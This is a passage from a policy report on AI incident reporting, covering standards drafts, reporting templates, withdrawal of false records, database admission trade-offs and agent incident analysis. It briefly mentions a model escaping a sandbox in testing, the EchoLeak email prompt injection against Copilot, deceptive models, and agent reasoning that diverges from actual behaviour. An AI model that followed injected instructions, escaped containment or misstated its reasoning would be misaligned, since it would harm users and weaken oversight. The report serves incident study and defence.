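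### From 29 criteria to a draft international standard

In spring 2025 the OECD asked a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, to turn its framework into a standard. The committee agreed, and the project became ISO/IEC 25870. Its editor, Michael Garris of MITRE, described the draft at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. By then the draft had 36 data elements in five categories, according to his *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The largest category describes the incident and the harm involved.

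The original proposal covered reports of incidents "that have occurred", though it did not exclude incidents that caused no harm. The working definition is now an event "associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", and a note to it includes near misses. The OECD's definitions classify near misses as hazards, while the EU's rules on serious incidents exclude them.

The new definition is very broad. "Associated with" doesn't require the AI system to have caused anything, and "can result" sets no minimum likelihood. The harm can also happen at any stage of a system's life, including development. A model that escaped from a sandbox during an internal test would clearly qualify, but a demonstration in which researchers got an agent to delete a dummy database might qualify too. This breadth causes few problems in a document that doesn't require anyone to report. If lawmakers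 copied the definition into a reporting duty without adding a threshold, the duty could produce a large number of trivial reports.

The draft deliberately leaves open who must report, which events they must report and who should receive the reports. It also doesn't cover how to design or run a reporting system. California and the EU can therefore keep their own thresholds and still exchange reports in one format. But two agencies could both follow the standard and produce figures that aren't comparable, because one received only reports of deaths and the other received reports of every near miss.

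In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00 and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. The project reached that stage on 7 July 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 25870*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS. Web searches turned up no later stage. The committee still has to produce three more drafts before publication, which Garris said was targeted for 19 October 2027.

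### CSET's three channels and its investigators

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has concentrated on a question that the ISO/IEC draft leaves open, namely who should report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed three channels that would operate together:

| Channel | Who reports | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
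| Mandatory | Organisations that a regulation covers | Consistent reports of the events lawmakers consider most important |
| Voluntary | Individuals and organisations, under less demanding rules | Events outside the legal duty |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdog groups | Harms that companies miss or would rather not mention |

All three would send reports to an independent outside body. The federal government would set minimum requirements, which agencies could adapt to their own industries.

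Dixon and Frase based this design partly on the failures of hospital reporting in the United States. Voluntary systems received few reports because hospitals had little reason to file them. States also adopted a common list of serious events in different ways, which made it hard to build a national dataset. A mandatory system would miss harms its designers had not foreseen, so Dixon and Frase wanted the other channels to catch them.

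The case for using all three kinds of reporting is strong, but the evidence that compulsory reporting makes people safer is weaker. Dixon and Frase cite places where compulsory reporting coincided with higher reporting rates and fewer adverse events. Those places may already have taken safety more seriously, which could explain both the reporting laws and the results.

In January 2025 CSET published a list of the information a mandatory report should contain. The full brief, also by Dixon and Frase, includes near misses in mandatory reporting. Its example is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. Dixon and Frase argue that such reports can reveal new risks and show what prevented the harm. They leave hazards to voluntary reporting, partly because a system that collected every issue and risk could become overwhelmed.

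CSET's definition of a near miss could cause the same problem. It covers harm that was avoided by chance or "intercepted" but, unlike the AI Incident Database's definition, doesn't require that whatever intercepted the harm was separate from the AI system. Read literally, CSET's definition would require a chatbot company to report every dangerous answer that its own filter blocked. Regulators could ask for individual reports when a person or an outside event prevented the harm, and for periodic totals when a built-in safeguard did.

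CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. Its investigators could look for causes that were unknown when the first report arrived. They could also estimate how many people had been exposed to the risk, which would help supply the missing denominators. The 2021 Tesla crash in Texas is a good argument for such an agency, because the police and the company disagreed until the NTSB examined the evidence. But the NTSB took almost 22 months to finish, so an AI database would still need a way to label claims in the meantime.

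Investigators also need records, so Dixon and Frase suggest an AI equivalent of a flight recorder. It could save details of the system's surroundings or a snapshot of the model's technical data during an incident. They acknowledge that companies might object because the recordings could expose trade secrets or create security problems.

Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, proposed a similar combination for the United States, with a compulsory federal repository of first-hand, validated reports and a channel that removes the names of whistleblowers and engineers. Turri also suggested linking incidents to a register of AI systems so that researchers could see which systems had no reports. A lack of reports wouldn't prove that a system was safe, but it would show researchers where to look for missing ones.

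### A template for facts that change

Sidhu and colleagues published a reporting template in July 2026 that handles uncertainty much better. The receiving agency gives the initial report an identifier, which the reporter reuses in follow-up and final reports. The reporter marks three dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage each as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter describes the system's visible behavior and the suspected causes separately.

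Suppose the logistics firm itself reports the loss of its customer data the day after discovering it, then sends a final report three weeks later. The main entries might look like this:

| Field | Initial report, 3 March | Final report, 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | Blank, and the agency assigns 417 | 417 |
| Reporter's role | Deployer | Deployer |
| Start date | 2 March (estimated) | 1 March (known) |
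| Detection date | 2 March (known) | 2 March (known) |
| End date | Unknown | 5 March (known) |
| What the system did | The agent ran a maintenance task, and staff then found the customer table empty | The agent ran a maintenance task but issued no delete command |
| Implicated system | Coding agent, main contributing system | No suitable option |
| Type of harm | Financial | Financial |
| Non-users affected | 1,200 customers (estimated) | 1,140 customers (known) |
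| Economic damage | Unknown | $18,000 (estimated) |
| Suspected factors | Model issue | Organisational context: an old clean-up script deleted the data |

The template handles the dates and figures well. A researcher can see that the firm first guessed when the loss began and later established the date from its logs. Because both reports have the same identifier, the correction isn't counted as a second incident.

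It is less suited to recording the most important change, that the agent was not responsible. The labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown" don't apply to the AI system's role. The firm can classify the agent as the main contributing system or another contributing system, but not as a system it had wrongly blamed. It could leave the agent out of the final report, but software could not then easily distinguish a system the firm had cleared from one it had forgotten to enter.

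The form for initial and follow-up reports also has no equivalent of the OECD's field for supporting material. It has no separate category for near misses, even though reporters must enter a type of harm and say who was affected. They must also give their first name and surname, which makes follow-up easier but would probably deter the frightened employee who first posted about the deletion. An agency could use the template for companies and give employees a shorter form with Turri's protections.

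Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies record the inputs, outputs, model version and settings needed to reconstruct an incident, because even a good template can't recover evidence that nobody kept. They also recommend storing these records so that any unauthorised change can be detected. They acknowledge a conflict with privacy, since detailed logs can contain sensitive information about users. A company that deletes too much to protect users may still have to answer "unknown" in its final report.

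### Can a report be both early and accurate?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that develop the most capable AI models, warned against deadlines "that don't allow for thorough analysis" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its presentation to the NIST workshop. Companies that will have to meet the deadlines have an interest in longer ones, but the concern is reasonable. US carmakers made a similar argument about rushed crash reports, and NHTSA later extended its shortest deadline from one day to five.

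Staged reporting answers much of this objection, because the first report doesn't need a thorough analysis. Sidhu and colleagues want initial reports to cover only what people can reasonably provide at that point, such as the system, the rough extent of the harm and the suspected causes. They note that the European Commission's forms also leave definitive causes to the final report, whereas the OECD's and CSET's formats require reporters to sort causes into detailed categories from the start. The logistics firm could have reported its missing data within hours, without having to explain why it was missing.

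Reporting in stages doesn't help if a company needs a long investigation to decide whether an event is reportable, as it may under California's rule on deceptive models. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting the deadline from when the company reasonably believes a reportable event has occurred, as Illinois does, but they would then need to require companies to correct reports of events that turn out not to be reportable.

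An early report can also cause harm before the final one arrives. If the agency published the firm's first report immediately, the agent's developer could lose customers over a failure that never happened. The agency could keep initial reports confidential for a short period, or publish them with a prominent "suspected" label. Confidentiality protects the developer better but delays the warning to other firms. If a failure could spread quickly, the agency should usually publish the labelled report immediately.

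The Frontier Model Forum also warned against accidentally making the sharing of safety information a trigger for mandatory reports. A developer might hesitate to tell its rivals about a new way of defeating its safeguards if doing so created a legal duty to report. Lawmakers can exempt the message without exempting the underlying event. If the event were exempt too, companies could avoid telling public authorities about a serious incident by discussing it only among themselves.

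### None of the published forms has a withdrawal option

The OECD's 29 criteria do not cover report versions, corrections or withdrawals. A reporter who discovered a mistake could send a second report and explain the mistake under "additional information", but an editor would have to notice that the two reports were related. CSET's list includes the company's response to an incident but no way to mark the report as false. Sidhu and colleagues link reports and let a later one correct an earlier one, but their three report types are initial, follow-up and final, with none for withdrawal.

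Garris named the five categories in the ISO/IEC 25870 draft but didn't list all 36 elements, so one of them might record a withdrawal. The standard wouldn't include a procedure for using it, because the draft doesn't cover how agencies run their systems. Garris's team had already compared the draft with the CVE catalogue, which keeps the numbers of rejected records, and with MAUDE, which adds corrections below the original text.

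The committee could solve the problem by adding three optional elements: the identifier of the earlier report, the new report's status and the reason for the change. The possible statuses would include "void", just as the format for drug reports includes nullification. Garris wants the standard to remain compatible with the OECD framework, and optional elements would leave existing OECD reports valid. The logistics firm could then mark incident 417 as void and give the clean-up script as the reason. Researchers could exclude the case automatically, and anyone could still read the original report to see why the firm had blamed the agent.

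## What the systems share, where they differ, and what each policy costs

Almost every system covered so far accepts a report before anyone has proved what caused the harm. The systems differ much more in what they do with the report afterwards.

| System | Minimum evidence | Near misses and hazards | Who checks | What happens to a false record | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One source for the essential event | Near misses are incidents, hazards are "issues" | Editors, mostly against the source | Revised, reclassified or removed, with no notice required | Records and their sources |
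| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles | Both are "hazards" | Language models sort the news, and nobody verifies it | No withdrawal procedure | Records and links to articles |
| Agent Incident Registry | A retrievable source and a quotation | Admits flaws and demonstrations, with a separate label for real harm | A curator and a second reviewer | Corrected in place, or tagged "not AI" | Records and quotations |
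| AIAAIC | A public account of an incident or controversy | Can enter as controversies | Human curators | Could stay as a controversy | Records, with some data for members only |
| VAERS (vaccines) | An illness after vaccination | Mostly actual illness | US health agencies, mainly for serious cases | Staff may review a suspicious report before adding it | Individual reports |
| EudraVigilance and FAERS (drugs) | In Europe, a reporter, a patient, a medicine and a reaction | Mostly actual reactions | Companies and regulators | Nullified under its old number, with a reason | In the US, case data and lists of deleted cases |
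| MAUDE (devices) | A device may have contributed to harm, or malfunctioned | Malfunctions that could cause serious harm if repeated | Mainly the manufacturer | Correction added below the original text | Reports and follow-ups |
| CVE (software flaws) | "Reasonable evidence" of a flaw | Hazards are its main subject | Often the product's maker | Tagged as disputed, or rejected under its old number | The number and normally the reason |
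| US automated-vehicle crashes | Notice of a crash, even if unverified | Minor crashes, but not near misses | The company, with some follow-up by NHTSA | New version under the same number | Most fields, though companies can hide three |
| NASA's pilot reports | A first-hand account | Near misses are a main subject | Analysts, without flight data | Hard to trace once the name is gone | Anonymised accounts |
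| California, New York and Illinois | The developer's discovery or reasonable belief | Only some deception by a model | A state agency, with no set method | Optional amendment, no withdrawal procedure | An anonymised annual summary |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | A reasonably likely link to serious harm | Neither | The provider, then a national authority | Complete report after an incomplete one, no withdrawal procedure | Nothing routinely |
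| Proposed formats (OECD, ISO/IEC, CSET) | Seven required fields in the OECD's version | ISO/IEC and CSET include near misses | Left open, though CSET wants independent investigators | No withdrawal option in the published forms | Left to each agency |

The organizations with the best evidence tend to publish the least. An EU authority could learn from a developer's logs whether a model was at fault, but it has no general duty to tell anyone else. The editors of the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read, have no right to see those logs.

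Systems receive more near-miss reports when reporting carries little risk for the reporter. Pilots who report get some protection from punishment, and a device maker's report doesn't count as an admission of fault.

The checker often has an interest in the result. Software makers judge many of the flaws in their own products, and AI developers decide whether an event meets the legal threshold. Outsiders can open a formal dispute with the CVE programme, but under the three US state laws they can only submit a report, which the agency may leave unread.

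Drug regulators and the CVE programme are the most careful with false records. Both mark a false record so that software can skip it, probably because other people use software to process their data in bulk. AI incident data is now used in much the same way, but most of the AI incident reporting systems in the table have no equivalent marker.

### What strict admission costs

An invented example gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a database receives 1,000 reports, of which 300 are true. Staff check every report. Their check confirms 60% of the true reports and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones:

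300 × 0.60 = 180 true reports confirmed

700 × 0.05 = 35 false reports passed

A strict database admits these 215 reports and rejects the other 785. About 84% of its records are true, compared with 30% of the reports it received. But it rejects 120 of the 300 true reports, or 40%.

An open database admits all 1,000 reports and gives each an evidence status. Someone who needs reliable cases can select the 215 confirmed reports, the same ones the strict database contains. Someone looking for unfamiliar failures can also read the 785 unconfirmed reports, about 15% of which are true.

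With the labels, researchers can also estimate how many reports are true, provided somebody has measured how accurate the check is. If T is the number of true reports, then:

0.60 × T + 0.05 × (1,000 − T) = 215, so T = 300

A strict database could allow the same calculation by publishing the number of reports it rejected, but outsiders could not read those reports.

Labelling adds work for staff. They examine 1,000 reports under either policy, but with labelling they must also keep 785 unconfirmed records up to date and answer complaints about them. In this example, 665 of those records are false, so many of the complaints would be justified.

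Kumar and colleagues admitted 113 records to the Agent Incident Registry in which the agent's role was debatable, and labeled them as such, which let them calculate how much these records could affect their results. Among the records they classed as showing an agent acting for itself, 33% involved real harm, or 32% with the debatable ones left out. When they resolved every debatable case in whichever direction would lower or raise the figure most, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

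In the invented example, every report is either entirely true or entirely false, and all true reports are equally easy to confirm. Real reports are often partly true. Reports of unfamiliar failures are also probably harder to confirm, so a strict database would lose more than 40% of those reports.

### Five reports of a new failure

Now suppose that five of the true reports describe a failure nobody has seen before. Analysts issue an alert once they have three confirmed reports of the same failure. Each report has a 60% chance of confirmation, and the result for one doesn't affect the others. The chances of confirming exactly three, four or five reports add up to:

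0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 = 0.6826

The alert therefore goes out 68% of the time. If each report has only a 30% chance of confirmation, the sum is:

0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.1631

The analysts would then miss the new failure about five times out of six, even though they had received five true reports of it.

The calculation assumes that the five confirmations are independent, but they might all depend on whether one developer releases its logs. The analysts would then confirm every report or none. The alert would go out 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second.

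Analysts with an open database could issue an alert after any three reports, confirmed or not. They would never miss this failure, but they would also issue many false alerts. If the 700 false reports were spread at random among 350 kinds of failure, about 113 of those kinds would have three or more.

With labels, analysts can use a rule between these extremes, such as three reports with at least one confirmed:

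| Rule for an alert | Chance of an alert if 60% of true reports are confirmed | Chance if 30% are confirmed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three confirmed reports | 68% | 16% | Fewer than 1 |
| Three reports, at least one confirmed | 99% | 83% | About 19 |
| Any three reports | 100% | 100% | About 113 |

Nineteen false alerts are a nuisance, but a small team could investigate them. A strict database can't use the middle rule because it has already discarded the unconfirmed reports.

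False reports would cluster because people repeat each other's stories. One viral rumour could easily produce three false reports of the same failure. Editors would have to merge reports of the same event before counting them, as is also necessary before calculating the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for a drug.

### What labels cannot fix

In many countries a publisher can be liable for defamation if it repeats a false accusation, even one labeled "alleged". An open database would therefore need legal advice and a quick way to handle complaints, which a volunteer project may struggle to afford. Fear of a lawsuit could also lead editors to remove true records about companies with aggressive lawyers.

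A label doesn't protect privacy either, because a confirmed report can expose a victim as badly as an unconfirmed one. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out a harmed person's name when it adds nothing to the account of the incident, so a summary might replace a name from a local news story with "elderly scam victims". This keeps the name out of the database's own summary, but the attached article still contains it.

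A flood of reports would damage both kinds of database. Suppose AI makes reports so easy to write that the number of false ones in the invented example rises from 700 to 7,000. If staff could check them all, they would confirm 350 false reports along with the same 180 true ones, so only 34% of the confirmed set would be true. If they still had time for only 1,000 checks and chose reports at random, they would confirm about 25 true reports instead of 180. The database would need a way to reduce or sort submissions before checking them, such as the European requirement that reporters be identifiable.

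Many users will also ignore the labels. Most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction, and a large study can lose the distinction between an allegation and a finding without anyone being careless. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harm as reported if somebody alleges it in a lawsuit or complaint, and their codebook has no field to separate those cases from proven ones. They warn readers that the databases contain allegations, and they avoid drawing conclusions about individual companies. But their material includes a case about Tesla's factory robots, apparently Incident 30, and anyone who downloads the pooled data would have to return to the original record to learn that its cause is in doubt.

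Showing only "confirmed" reports by default might help, because users would have to choose to include the rest. But it would also hide new failures from people who never change the settings.

### Deletion, correction and withdrawal for a repeated study

Suppose a researcher in 2026 counts 40 incidents in which coding agents destroyed data. One of them is incident 417, the data loss at the invented logistics firm. Editors later learn that an old script caused the loss. In 2028 another researcher repeats the analysis.

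| What the editors did | What the second researcher finds | Can they reproduce the count of 40? | Can they get the corrected count of 39? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the record | No trace of 417 | Only from an old copy | Yes, but without an explanation |
| Corrected it in place | A record that blames the script | Only if the editors kept the earlier version | Yes, if they also changed a field that software can read |
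| Left a withdrawal notice | Incident 417, marked as withdrawn, with a date and reason | Yes, if the original entry is still available | Yes |

Deletion is hardest to detect when a database is growing. If the editors had also added three older cases since 2026, the second researcher would count 42 incidents, two more than before, and could not tell from the total that a record had been deleted.

Correcting a report in place works well when only a detail was wrong and the central claim still stands. It is riskier when the correction changes the stated cause. The second researcher might search for "coding agent", find 417 because the corrected text still mentions one, and count it again.

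A withdrawal notice alone may not be enough to reproduce the old result. If the notice replaces the original description, as in the CVE catalogue, the second researcher can't easily see why the first one included the record. Researchers also need dates. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporting systems automatically record when each report was submitted. If editors also recorded the time of each withdrawal, a researcher could reconstruct what the database contained on any day.

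Frozen copies, like the Agent Incident Registry's, solve part of the problem with little effort. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of any copy they use, because even merging two names for one company can change its incident count. But a frozen copy also keeps every mistake it contained. A researcher needs both the old copy, to repeat the original analysis, and a list of later withdrawals, to check whether the result still holds.

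The case for deletion is strongest when a record names a private person. If a record accuses a man of making deepfake pornography and a court later clears him, a notice that repeats his name would prolong the harm. The editors could delete the text and leave only the record's number, the date and a general reason, so that later researchers could still account for the missing record.

### How cleaning changes the answer

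Even if a database admits everything, researchers who use it must still decide which records to count. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for US records about chatbots and self-harm. They found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. Many were duplicates or articles about a general problem. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database contained six individual cases for 2025, so the cleaned OECD figure was probably too low, but the original 77 was far more misleading.

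The study by Allmendinger and colleagues did this kind of cleaning on a much larger scale. They took the AI Incident Database as it stood on 1 September 2026 and the other two databases as they stood a week later, and combined them as follows:

1. They joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or the address of a news article.
2. A language model screened the remaining OECD records. It kept a record only if harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part in it, which removed hazards and ordinary malware.
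3. Software grouped records with similar wording that were dated within 45 days of each other.
4. A language model divided each group into separate incidents. If it was unsure whether two records described the same incident, its instructions were to keep them apart.
5. The model compared similar pairs again. If it judged two records to be the same, two more runs checked the decision without seeing the first answer, and the majority decided.

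The result was 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues had found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, so most of its entries did not count as separate incidents. They were hazards, duplicates, or incidents already recorded in another database.

The 45-day window is much less likely than the OECD's four-day window to split one event into two incidents, but a lawsuit filed six months later could still become a second incident if no article linked it to the event. Screening was also uneven because the model screened only OECD records, so a near miss could enter through the AI Incident Database but not through the OECD monitor. A label added later can mark cases in which nobody was harmed, but a researcher would have to know to use it.

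Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They excluded 6,771 incidents that did not involve a company that files reports with the US securities regulator. They excluded another 329 because the company had no suitable filing before or after the event, leaving 1,901.

The smaller set of 1,901 incidents has a very different mix from the larger set of 9,001. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud with deepfakes, makes up 43% of the larger set but only 8% of the smaller one, often because nobody knows which company's system the criminals used. Failures of the AI system itself make up 13% of the larger set and 30% of the smaller. The selection suits a study of company filings, but anyone who used the smaller set to decide which AI harms are most common would get the wrong answer.

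In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company's filings had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and still did not mention it in the next filing. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much this result depended on their choices:

| Choice | Incidents whose type of risk never appeared |
|---|---|
| 24 types of risk, dated by when the harm began where possible | 50% |
| The same types, dated by the database's own date | 47% |
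| 7 broad areas of risk | 42% |
| Any mention of harm from AI | 26% |

The choice of date made little difference, although the database's date was typically 117 days after the harm began. The choice of categories mattered much more, especially for harms to society as a whole, such as political disinformation. Companies had failed to mention 98% of these harms when the study used 24 types, but only 58% when it used seven broader areas, because a warning about fraud then counted as a warning about disinformation. The narrower categories are more convincing here, but readers can judge this only because the study reports both results.

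The language model that labelled the incidents agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Both judged the same records, so their agreement doesn't show whether the reported incidents happened.

### Why public records seldom explain a failure

A confirmed record may still lack the information needed to prevent the next failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for example its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles information, such as overlooking an error message, though the paper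 doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs three kinds of evidence that public databases rarely have:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent received, the reasoning it wrote down and what it did |
| System documents and access | Which version was running, what had recently changed, and whether the failure happens again |
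| Information about tools | What the agent had permission to do, and whether a tool returned an error |

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example because the public record is unusually detailed. Researchers described the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number. But the public can't tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden text as an attacker's instructions, or recognised them and followed them anyway. Those faults could need different repairs. To find out which one occurred and check the repair, an investigator would need the agent's logs and written reasoning, and a record of how Microsoft had changed its defences.

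Broad categories can hide the same sort of difference. Two self-driving cars of the same model might crash and cause similar injuries, one because the car ahead braked unexpectedly and the other because the software misread a stop sign. A database could easily give both crashes the same labels, but an engineer trying to prevent another crash would need to know what caused each one.

Logs don't always show what caused an incident, because an agent's written reasoning can differ from what produced its behaviour. Developers may also be unsure of the cause even when they have all the evidence. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

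Logs may also be deleted before an editor asks for them. When Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and under agreements with some customers, it kept none. If harm typically begins 117 days before the date in a database, logs of the first failure could be gone by that date. The paper recommends that companies keep full logs for a set period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. Companies could publish a redacted version in the report and show investigators the rest.

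Keeping logs longer only for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a customer's money, would limit the risk to privacy and trade secrets. It would also lose the evidence when an agent failed in a setting nobody had considered risky.
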